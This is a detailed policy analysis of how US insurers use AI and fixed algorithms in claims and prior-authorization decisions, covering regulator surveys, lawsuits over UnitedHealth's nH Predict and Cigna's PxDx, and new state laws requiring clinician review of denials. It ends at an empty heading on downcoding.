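According to the survey report's summary, "12% of companies use AI for denying prior authorizations". That figure overstates use because it counts nine insurers in the individual market, five of which were still doing research. Four insurers, or 5%, had such a system in live use. Even those four may not have let software issue denials, since "review for denial" also describes software that picks out doubtful requests for a clinician.

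In their written comments, the insurers mostly described having software approve requests and a person handle every possible denial. One company wrote that software from its vendor, Cohere, looks for patterns in requests that clinicians reviewed in the past, estimates the probability that a new request is medically necessary, and approves the request if the probability passes a set threshold. Several other insurers wrote that their vendors may automate approvals but not denials.

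Insurers can also decide against a patient or doctor outside prior authorization. In the individual market, 18 insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for downcoding, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Twenty, possibly including some of the same insurers, were using, planning or exploring it to determine whether someone is eligible for a benefit, and half of those had a system in live use. An insurer could automate downcoding and still truthfully say that it doesn't use AI to deny prior authorizations.

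### How much people are involved

The states also asked insurers to classify their algorithms by the part people play. "Automation" meant the algorithm runs without anyone intervening, "augmentation" meant it suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "support" meant it provides information without suggesting an answer.

Of 84 insurers, 54 said none of their algorithms were automated. Another 27 put the automated share between 0.1% and 5%, one said 20%, and two said 75%. The 54 include 14 that put all their algorithms under "other". Some companies explained that they didn't use AI for decisions or were still exploring it.

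These are percentages of algorithms, not decisions. Suppose an insurer has 20 algorithms, one that approves 300,000 requests a year by itself and 19 that help staff decide another 100,000. The insurer would correctly report 5% automation, although software alone decides three quarters of its requests. One company complained that the question was badly worded and asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The answers would have been much more useful if the states had specified what to count beforehand.

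Another question asked how much people intervene. One insurer requires a person to review an AI project's output before anyone acts on it if the project carries a significant risk of harming patients or members. Another wrote that AI should inform human decisions but not replace them. Such answers identify the formal decision-maker, but none of the published answers to this question gives a figure for how often people override the AI.

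One company came closer to addressing who effectively makes the decision when it described how it monitors results. Its methods can include tracking how long decisions take, to detect staff who rely too readily on information from AI.

### Car, home and life insurers

Regulators had already surveyed other kinds of insurer, including car insurers, whose answers were due in October 2021, according to NAIC's *Data Call*. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reports that claims was the most common use of AI among the 193 car insurers that responded. Gaffney adds that 96 of them used models to give adjusters information and 58 to assign claims. Fifty, about a quarter of those that responded, used models to determine settlement amounts, but that count doesn't show how often adjusters changed the amounts.

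In the home survey, 54% of companies used AI in claims. Over 60% of the models for triage and for recovering money from third parties augmented human decisions. Insurers classified over 60% of the models that estimated losses from images as only supporting human decisions. That is debatable, because an adjuster may well treat a model's $8,000 estimate of roof damage as a suggested answer. A couple of insurers were researching models for approving or denying claims.

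Insurers reported far more automation in underwriting than in claims. NAIC (2023) found that 29 life insurers used models to approve or deny applications automatically, while 25 used them in decisions that were not automated. The table shows how home and life insurers classified their underwriting models. The life figures include pricing and come from NAIC slides on the same survey.

| Part played by the model | Home | Life |
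|---|---|---|
| Automates the decision | About a half | 48% |
| Suggests an answer to a person | About a sixth | 16% |
| Provides information only | About a third | 14% |
| Other | – | 22% |

These are again shares of models, so they don't show how many applicants software refused. Mayer Brown (2023) reports that 34% of life insurers used any AI in underwriting. Still, applicants seem more likely than claimants to get a decision that no person looked at. Insurers may be more cautious with claims because a claimant has already paid for cover and can sue for breach of the policy, whereas a refused applicant can usually try another company.

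Among health insurers, 24 of 84 had a process for applicants to contest an adverse underwriting decision. US law stops health insurers from refusing most applicants for major medical cover because of their health, so many of the companies may have made no such decisions.

Humphreys reports that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers were using, planning or exploring AI. The surveys took place in roughly that order, but the figures can't be read as a trend because each survey covers a different business and the definitions of AI differ. The car and home surveys left out generalized linear models, a standard statistical method that the life and health surveys counted as AI. To measure whether decisions are moving from staff to software, regulators would have to ask the same kind of insurer the same question twice. Gaffney's 2023 memo and Humphreys's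 2025 memo both list the level of decision-making as a subject for further work.

### What claims professionals say

In 2026, Sedgwick, which sells claims services to insurers, published a study called *Future-ready property claims*. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management, the study estimates that between 58% and 82% of insurers use AI. Only 12% describe their AI capabilities as fully mature, and 7% report success at scale.

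The 82% is also the share that use AI for routine tasks, such as extracting data from documents and answering customers automatically. Much of this use may not involve deciding claims, since an insurer can have software read every invoice while adjusters still decide every payment.

The study also found that 75% of claims professionals believe AI needs human oversight. This is an opinion about what should happen, and people who work very differently could share it. An adjuster who checks every estimate against the photographs would probably agree, but so might one who approves 70 estimates a day without opening a photograph.

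Sedgwick has a commercial interest in these findings, because insurers that are disappointed with their technology and need skilled staff are likely customers. Carrier Management also doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions, so the numbers deserve less weight than the regulators' counts. David Guaragna, a managing director at Sedgwick, acknowledges that the simplest claims may not need people. Tim Parker, a claims professional interviewed for the same article, described tools that examine a claim and indicate whether a person needs to judge it, which means the software chooses which claims people oversee.

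### What doctors and the public report

In a presentation published by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, Carroll (2025) reports that 61% of physicians are concerned that AI is increasing prior authorization denials or will increase them. This figure measures concern and doesn't separate physicians who think AI is already increasing denials from those who expect it to later, so it can't be used to estimate how many denials AI has caused.

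Doctors also have little way of knowing whether an insurer used AI. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have done so. A denial letter may look the same whether a clinician studied the file carefully or just signed what the software prepared.

Doctors can see that many denials are overturned when challenged. Carroll cites KFF's finding that patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. So of every 1,000 denials, about 96 were reversed and 883 were never appealed. The reversals give doctors good reason to distrust the process, but clinicians working without AI could have made the same mistakes.

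Patients' answers show the harm more directly. In a KFF survey that Carroll also cites, 26% of patients with denied claims had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, and 24% said their health declined. These patients were unlikely to know whether software was responsible. General opinion polls are even weaker evidence. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* cites a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI in general, not its use in insurance specifically.

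### How the executives' testimony fits

In early 2026, executives of Cigna, UnitedHealth Group and other large health insurers appeared before the US House Ways and Means Committee. David Cordani, Cigna's chief executive, told the committee that AI is "never used for a denial". KFF Health News reports that the executives, when pressed, either denied using the most advanced technology to reject requests and claims or avoided the subject.

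Both sides may be sincere, although this sounds incompatible with what doctors fear. For example, a doctor might request a scan for a patient with back pain, whose health plan covers the scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. If the plan's software misreads the scanned letter that proves the patient had physiotherapy, it finds no physiotherapy in the medical records. It can't approve the request, so it sends a clinician a summary that lists the requirement as unmet. She reads the summary and denies the scan.

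The insurer can tell a regulator that it uses AI to review requests for approval and not for denial, because it designed the system that way. Its chief executive can tell Congress that a clinician, not AI, denied the scan. The clinician can say that AI needs human oversight and that she provides it. The patient's doctor, if she learns about the misread letter, can say that AI caused the denial. The executive uses "deny" to mean issuing the decision, while the doctor uses it to mean causing that outcome.

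The meaning of "AI" varies just as much. The states' definition in the health survey excluded software that follows steps a person set in advance. An insurer could therefore use a fixed rule to refuse requests and still report that it used no AI to deny them. Lemonade's promise about AI also allowed refusals by rule. KFF Health News quotes a Cigna spokesperson as saying that the company's claims-denial process "is not powered by AI", but this doesn't show how much of the process is automatic.

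The imagined clinician might have found the letter if she had opened the records herself. Mello and colleagues worry that AI summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the complex ones without an AI summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. The insurer in the example could not sign that statement, although everything it told the regulator and Congress was true. Regulators could ask in their next survey for the share of denials in which the reviewer opened the original records.

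## What lawsuits and investigations reveal about human review

A lawsuit can force an insurer to hand over training materials, pay plans and disciplinary records, whereas a regulator's survey relies on what insurers are willing to disclose. Former employees sometimes give reporters similar documents. These documents can show how long a doctor spent on a denial, or what happened to staff who disagreed with the software.

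Little of this material has been tested at trial. Complaints contain allegations. Internal documents and sworn statements are evidence, but each side selects the ones that help its case. A judge who lets a case proceed usually assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so the ruling doesn't establish what the insurer did.

### nH Predict and the people who use it

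In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of letting software called nH Predict decide whether to keep paying for care like his. According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. After a month without exercise, he began physical therapy in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth, which provided his Medicare Advantage plan, paid from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped because it considered further days medically unnecessary, although his therapist's notes still recorded muscle weakness or paralysis. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

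nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Since July 2019, naviHealth has reviewed post-acute care (care that follows a hospital stay) for UnitedHealth's plans. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the software estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function she will regain there and how intensive her therapy will be. It also estimates her risk of returning to hospital, the help she will need afterwards, and where similar patients went when they left. The plaintiffs say it does this by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

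An estimate of how long a patient will need care can be accurate and still be a bad limit on coverage. If half of the patients most like Lokken went home within 17 days, an estimate of 17 days would be correct as a median, but the other half would have needed longer. The lawsuit is therefore mainly about how staff used the estimate.

naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. Some 460 coordinators handle requests for admission, and 1,500 handle patients who are already in a facility. A coordinator may approve care but not deny it. If she can't establish that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who approves or denies it. UnitedHealth Group maintains that the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on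 nH Predict.

Coordinators do use nH Predict to help set the date when they will collect a patient's records and either extend the stay or refer the case. The company adds that the coordinator makes the final choice. Still, a patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage a week earlier than one reviewed on day 21. The estimate could therefore influence when a patient risks a denial, even if the doctor who issues the denial has never seen the estimate.

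The company says that its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny admission requests, and that its coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023. This implies that coordinators did use it for some part of the reviews before then.

Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that UnitedHealth publicly describes nH Predict as a care-support tool that it shares with providers and caregivers. The plaintiffs allege that employees refused to give patients and doctors the tool's reports, saying they were proprietary.

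### The alleged 1% target

The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined or fired those who departed from the projection. They take this from an investigation by the health news site STAT, based on staff accounts. Their allegation that employees were told not to deviate from the software rests on "information and belief", the legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

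For a single patient with a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so the target would make more sense as an average across patients. A coordinator with 20 such patients would have 340 projected days and a margin of 3.4 days. If she gave one patient an extra week, the others would have to leave a total of 3.6 days early to keep her within that margin. She could still approve care for any individual, but each long stay would add pressure to shorten the others.

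UnitedHealth argued that it should not have to produce the coordinators' performance targets, because coordinators don't deny care and their targets could not show that medical directors relied on nH Predict. That argument holds if the doctor's sign-off is the only decision that matters, but coordinators choose which patients a doctor considers for denial, and a length-of-stay target could affect that choice. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled that the documents about coordinators were directly relevant.

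The company also agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on the number or percentage of requests they approved or denied. Such documents would rule out a bonus for denials, but not targets for review speed or patients' length of stay.

### The promise in the policy documents

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven original claims, including those for fraud, because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith proceed.

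Those two claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about members' care. The court can decide whether the company kept this promise without interpreting Medicare's rules or judging whether anyone needed more therapy. UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to reconsider because it thought the claims would still require the court to interpret Medicare's rules. He refused in June 2025 but confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of the policy documents.

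The case therefore depends on the difference between who formally made the decisions and who made them in practice. UnitedHealth maintains that doctors made every denial. Simeon Morbey and the plaintiffs' other lawyers argue in their *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that nH Predict's "recommendations" dictated the outcome in practice. If a doctor signed each denial but the software had effectively settled it, the court would have to decide whether the doctor "made" the decision in the sense the policy promised.

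UnitedHealth could win or lose whether or not its doctors were right that patients were ready to go home, so a ruling would not settle that medical question.

### What UnitedHealth has to produce

By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents but was refusing to produce others. On March 9, Elkins granted part of the plaintiffs' request. The table summarises the *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

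| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Review of nursing-facility care | Policies and training since January 2017, and all documents that discuss nH Predict | Documents about rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals, who built it, and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
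| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on post-acute care and the savings expected from it | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI or nH Predict in post-acute care | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
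| Internal AI Review Board | Its members and its reviews of nH Predict | – |
| Notices that end coverage | Names of the staff involved in the cases of 300 members | Names for the remaining members |

Elkins allowed the plaintiffs access to documents from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, because they could show whether denials, training and incentives changed afterwards. The plaintiffs will find it hard to test the software's accuracy without the source code and data, but much easier to find out what managers told staff to do with it.

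The court later extended the deadline for producing these documents, with the plaintiffs' agreement. As of August 2026, the lawyers had not questioned any witnesses under oath, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members, under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Fact-gathering ends in March 2027. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, but at least five of the eight patients have already died.

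In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also propose to measure the loss partly by how much members overpaid for a review they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved. It also points out that many members pay no premium. No court has yet found that nH Predict denied anyone care.

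### The rise in denials before and after 2019

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the source of the best-known figures in the case: UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose every year as the company introduced automated processes, according to a committee statement reported by Axios (2024). The inquiry also covered Humana and CVS, and found that all three insurers denied post-acute requests far more often than requests for other care, according to the American Hospital Association's summary (2024).

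The increase is evidence that UnitedHealth became stricter or that the requests changed, but it doesn't show that nH Predict was the cause. The software was in use for half of 2019, so that year is not a clean baseline. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and a naviHealth manager has sworn that the company does not use nH Predict for either. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict her, and Elkins accepted the point. If denials rose mostly in those hospitals, nH Predict could not explain the increase.

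The Senate figures also cover prior authorization, while several of the named plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay. The plaintiffs' lawyers stress that these cases are similar, since most denials came after 8 to 19 days. However, the 8-day case, Darlene Buckner's, was a hospital stay after heart surgery, and UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a tool for nursing-facility stays. The similar timing may therefore come partly from how the company schedules reviews in general.

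According to its summary, the Senate report also discusses UnitedHealth's model for automatic authorization, its system for managing home health care and a proposed tool to flag likely appeals. An insurer could use the appeals tool to review doubtful denials again, or to be careful only with people likely to appeal.

The documents from 2017 onwards could help distinguish between these explanations. If denials rose at nursing facilities when coordinators received new targets, but stayed level at the rehabilitation hospitals, the plaintiffs' account would be much more plausible.

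The problem continued after the Senate report. On July 15, 2026, two senators wrote to the chief executives of the three insurers after a federal inspector general found continuing and sometimes worsening barriers to post-acute care, according to LeadingAge's *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials*.

### The 90% reversal rate

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that UnitedHealth knows it. They base this figure on a later paragraph of the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, which alleges that over 90% of denials are reversed through the company's internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. They again make this allegation "upon information and belief" and give no data. The figure can refer only to denials that were appealed, since the plaintiffs also say that hardly anyone appeals.

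Even as a rate for appeals, the figure leaves out an important stage. A patient whose nursing care is about to end can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews such decisions for Medicare, and then ask it to reconsider. The complaint describes ten of these rulings in the cases of Glennette Kell, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. The only one in a patient's favor was on Kell's first appeal, on September 27, 2023. UnitedHealth then issued new denials, and Kell lost her next appeal on October 10.

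Three people are too few to establish a success rate, and people who won their appeals and received care would have less reason to sue. But these three people's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that nine in ten appeals succeed at every stage. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest cases that reach an administrative law judge. If so, many reversals at that stage show that the company preferred to pay, which is weaker evidence of error than a ruling on the patient's condition.

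The plaintiffs say people appeal 0.2% of denials. That figure comes from KFF's study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. PBS reports the same rate for more than 49 million denials in 2021. KFF found a much higher appeal rate for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage.

Neither the plaintiffs' figures nor KFF's show how many denials were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every unsuccessful appeal was rightly refused, the number of wrong denials would fall within the following range.

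| | Plaintiffs' figures | KFF's Medicare Advantage figures |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | 81.7% |
| Wrong denials, if all the unappealed ones were right | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Wrong denials, if all the unappealed ones were wrong | 99.98% | 97.9% |

Independent doctors could narrow this range quickly by rereading a random sample of unappealed denials. If the parties chose the 300 members in Elkins's order at random and had their medical files reviewed, they could estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points. But the order covers only the names and contact details of staff, and it doesn't specify how to choose the 300.

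### Cigna's batches of denials

In the UnitedHealth case, the length of each doctor's review is still unknown. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal Cigna records that include a figure for how long its doctors' reviews took.

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks claims against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a doctor bills for a test that doesn't match the patient's diagnosis on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to one of Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said the directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

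Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The average comes from the company's documents. The Hospitalist calls it the average time to process a claim, which is misleading because it measures the doctors' time, not how long claimants waited.

ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the 1.2-second figure, but we can check it against monthly denial counts. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked eight hours a day for 40 days and did nothing else, she had less than 10 seconds for each claim. Even if the 1.2-second figure is too low, the true time was almost certainly too short to read a medical record. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they had cleared PxDx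 cases.

The files also show why Cigna wanted the system. According to former executives, an ordinary denial goes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Cigna's staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had cost even $200 to review properly, Cigna would have lost more than $1 million a year, so the saving depended on doctors not reviewing the claims. Cigna's staff acknowledged the "negative customer experience" and added the test anyway. In another document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

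Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings by approving correctly coded claims. It also said the system denies nobody care, because the review happens after the treatment. That is true, but the patient may still get the bill. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He also confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviews those claims.

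PxDx is a fixed list, which helps explain how Cigna's chief executive could tell Congress that the company never uses AI for a denial. A case at Cigna also shows why a second look by a person may not help. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he had a deficiency. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor read more than the first had, including his records, but upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find one. An outside reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test.

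Cigna members sued the insurer in federal court in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025, the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and the court found it plausible that signing off on results from Cigna's PxDx software did not meet that term. As in the UnitedHealth case, the claim could proceed because of the insurer's own wording. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

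### The Labor Department's case against UMR

In 2023, the US Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles claims for employers' health plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied emergency-room claims based on diagnosis codes alone. It also alleged that for about three years UMR had denied every claim for urine drug screening without considering whether the patient needed it. UMR later settled for about $20 million, so no trial established how it had reviewed the claims.

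The rule described in the emergency-room allegation would wrongly refuse claims even if software applied it perfectly. The legal test is whether an ordinary person with the patient's symptoms would have thought it was an emergency. A man with crushing chest pain may go to hospital and learn that he has heartburn. The code on his bill is for heartburn, so a rule based only on the code would refuse the claim. Someone would have to read the notes from his arrival to find out why he went.

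### Colossus and the people who tune software

Car insurers faced a similar dispute long before language models. Many of them valued injury claims with Colossus, a program sold by Computer Sciences Corporation. An adjuster entered the claimant's injuries and treatment, and Colossus produced a settlement range. Each insurer first had to "tune" the program, using past claims to set the dollar value of injuries.

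The choice of which past claims to include could change every later offer. Suppose five similar neck injuries settled for $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $22,000. Their average is $12,000. If the insurer leaves out the largest as unusual, the average falls to $9,500, and every claimant with that injury gets an offer about 21% lower. An adjuster might follow the software without knowing that anyone had removed a case, and whoever chose the sample would then effectively be making the decision.

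In *Low Ball*, a 2012 report for the Consumer Federation of America, Romano and Hunter argued that insurers could tune Colossus to produce low offers and then press adjusters to stay within its range. Romano had worked with the program inside the industry. This pressure resembles the alleged 1% target at naviHealth, which concerned days in a nursing home rather than settlement amounts.

State regulators examined how Allstate used Colossus, and in 2010 the company agreed to pay $10 million and change its practices. The examiners criticised inconsistent tuning and oversight but did not find that Allstate had systematically underpaid injury claims. Their findings support consumer advocates' broader complaint less well than the narrower one that managers had poor control over a program that influenced many settlements.

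### Who gets the extra scrutiny

*Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, concerns how claims are handled before anyone approves or denies them. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, filed a claim for storm damage and alleges that State Farm put her through unusual delay and paperwork. Her lawyers argue that the company's fraud-screening software sends Black homeowners' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white homeowners'. They rely partly on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, in which Black respondents reported more paperwork and longer waits.

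The survey is evidence of a difference in treatment, but customers can't see which software handled their claims or whether an employee chose to ask for the extra documents. In 2023, the court dismissed some of the plaintiffs' legal claims and allowed one under the Fair Housing Act to proceed. For that claim, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that State Farm intended to discriminate, but they do have to connect the difference in treatment to a specific company practice.

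Denial rates might not show this harm at all. Suppose software refers 30% of Black customers' claims and 20% of white customers' claims to an investigator, and the investigators eventually pay every honest claim in full. Both groups have the same denial rate, but Black customers are 50% more likely to have to wait for an investigation. To detect the difference, a court would need State Farm's referral records for each claim, including who or what made the referral, and a reliable way to determine each customer's race.

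## Which decisions the law reserves for people

Courts let parts of the cases against UnitedHealth and Cigna proceed because the insurers had promised in their documents that medical staff would make certain decisions. A growing number of US states now require this by law, whatever an insurer has promised. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws on AI in health coverage decisions in 2026 and six that did so earlier.

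The seven new laws differ more than RISE Health suggests when it says they share one principle, that an algorithm doesn't get the final word on a denial. Some require only that a person be involved, and an insurer can arrange that without changing who effectively decides.

### What the person has to do

A sole-basis rule forbids an adverse decision that rests on software alone. Iowa has had one since July 1, 2026. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) lets a company that reviews prior authorization requests use AI for a first look, but not "as the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity. (Downgrading includes treating an urgent request as a routine one.) The clause doesn't specify how much a person has to contribute, so if a nurse adds one line to the software's summary, the software is arguably no longer the only basis for the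 denial.

Iowa relies on this clause by itself for only six months. For requests made on or after January 1, 2027, only another doctor in the same or a similar specialty can deny a doctor's request, and must sign a statement of the reasons. A different reviewer must handle any appeal.

*California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires a licensed clinician who is competent in the specific medical issues to decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The Washington State Legislature adopted much of this wording in *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which took effect on June 11, 2026.

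Alabama's law, in force since October 1, 2026, also belongs in this group. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires that a denial "always be made by" a licensed physician or another professional who is competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation. Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' commentary, reads this as a duty to evaluate the recommendation, but the text requires only that the professional be competent to do so. The law is easy to mistake for a sole-basis rule because the original bill's synopsis described a ban on "depending exclusively" on AI, but the final act contains no such ban.

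Georgia requires less of its clinicians. From January 1, 2027, under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), software may not issue a denial until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". RISE Health describes this as review and approval by a licensed provider, which is stricter than the bill's wording. The software also may not "supersede" the clinical peer's judgement, but this protects a patient only if the peer has formed a judgement. An earlier draft, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, had a sole-basis clause instead.

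Utah goes further and regulates how the reviewer reaches her decision. From January 1, 2027, the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires that whoever denies a request on medical grounds "exercises independent medical judgment" and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A reviewer who lacks knowledge of the patient's condition may instead consult a specialist. She then doesn't have to exercise independent judgment, but she still can't rely solely on others' recommendations. Arizona has a similar rule from 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

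Texas may have the strictest law. The Kansas researchers say its 2025 health insurance law bars AI from making adverse determinations about medical necessity and limits it to administrative support and fraud detection. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the same law as barring AI from making these determinations without human oversight, which would allow AI a much larger role in them.

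Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have required a "qualified human professional" to review each denial before it became final. Mondaq points out that the bill neither required independent judgement nor stopped the reviewer from relying on the AI's output. It never became law. FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026) shows that the House moved it to the Rules Committee on February 11, and LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3675* (2026) records nothing after its referral to committee. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) still called it pending on July 2, but the session had ended by then. Colorado did pass a law, effective January 2027, which RISE Health's summary says requires a qualified professional to review a medical-necessity denial before it goes out.

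### One quick sign-off under six rules

In the imagined case of the patient with back pain, the plan's software misread the letter proving that he had already had the required physiotherapy. Suppose a licensed clinician reads the software's summary but not the patient's records, and signs the denial after 40 seconds. The last column of the table is an interpretation of each rule's wording, not a court's ruling.

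| Rule | What it requires | The 40-second denial |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, until the end of 2026 | Software is not the sole basis | Unclear, because her reading of the summary may or may not count as a second basis |
| Oklahoma's failed bill | A qualified person reviews the denial first | Probably lawful |
| Georgia, from 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in a review | Probably lawful |
| Alabama | A competent clinician makes the decision | Probably lawful |
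| California and Washington | A clinician decides after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Probably unlawful, because she didn't look at his history |
| Utah, from 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement | Probably unlawful |

The patient would have received the scan if the clinician had opened his records, so the stricter rules address the right failure. But they are harder to enforce, because neither the patient nor his doctor can see how long she spent on the case.

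Some state laws help doctors discuss a denial with a clinician. In California, the denial sent to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. Iowa will give the doctor a right to a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days of the denial. If the reviewer overlooked a document, such as a physiotherapy letter, the doctor can quickly correct the mistake by phone. Washington requires the insurer to disclose the credentials of whoever had "clinical oversight" of the decision, which is less useful because it doesn't tell the doctor how to reach that person.

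### Approvals, paperwork and care already given

Most of these laws let software approve requests without a person. Washington's law allows algorithms to "process and approve" them. The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, has described the massive volume of requests that insurers face (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee*, 2026). If a clinician had to read every request, patients with straightforward cases would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

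The two kinds of mistake also fall on different people. When software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer usually bears most of the cost, and it can fix or switch off the software. When software wrongly denies one, the patient goes without. As the sponsor of Georgia's law, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, told WSB-TV, a person should review the information "before they turn you down". (California's text is less tidy than the others. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which read literally would include approvals, but another part of the same law allows the plan's ordinary personnel to approve requests.)

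The restriction to medical necessity is partly historical. KFF notes that states have mostly updated their existing rules on utilization review, which already concerned individual judgements about whether a patient needs care. In California, for example, an analysis for the State Assembly describes review by a licensed, competent clinician as part of existing law. A medical licence is also an obvious qualification for judging whether someone needs a scan, but it is little help in deciding whether the policy excludes scans.

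As a result, software can often still refuse a request because a form is incomplete or the doctor is outside the network. The line between these denials and medical ones isn't always clear. An insurer could describe the back-pain denial as a medical judgement (the patient should try physiotherapy first) or as a paperwork problem (no proof of physiotherapy). Most of the protections above apply only to medical judgements, so insurers would have some reason to prefer the paperwork label. Utah requires them to report how many requests they deny because of incomplete information, and a sudden rise in that number after January 2027 would be worth investigating.

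Several of the laws also apply only before treatment. Alabama defines utilization review as decisions on prior authorization requests, and the rules in Iowa, Utah and Washington are also limited to those requests. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test after he had taken it, so a rule limited to prior authorization would not have helped him. California's law covers reviews before, during and after care.

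Alabama's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers only systems that can improve from experience, which excludes a fixed list like Cigna's PxDx. California's rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer couldn't avoid it by using simpler software. Washington defines AI as machine learning but separately forbids using algorithms to deny care on medical grounds without human review, which probably has much the same effect as California's rule.

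### Downcoding in Indiana and Illinois

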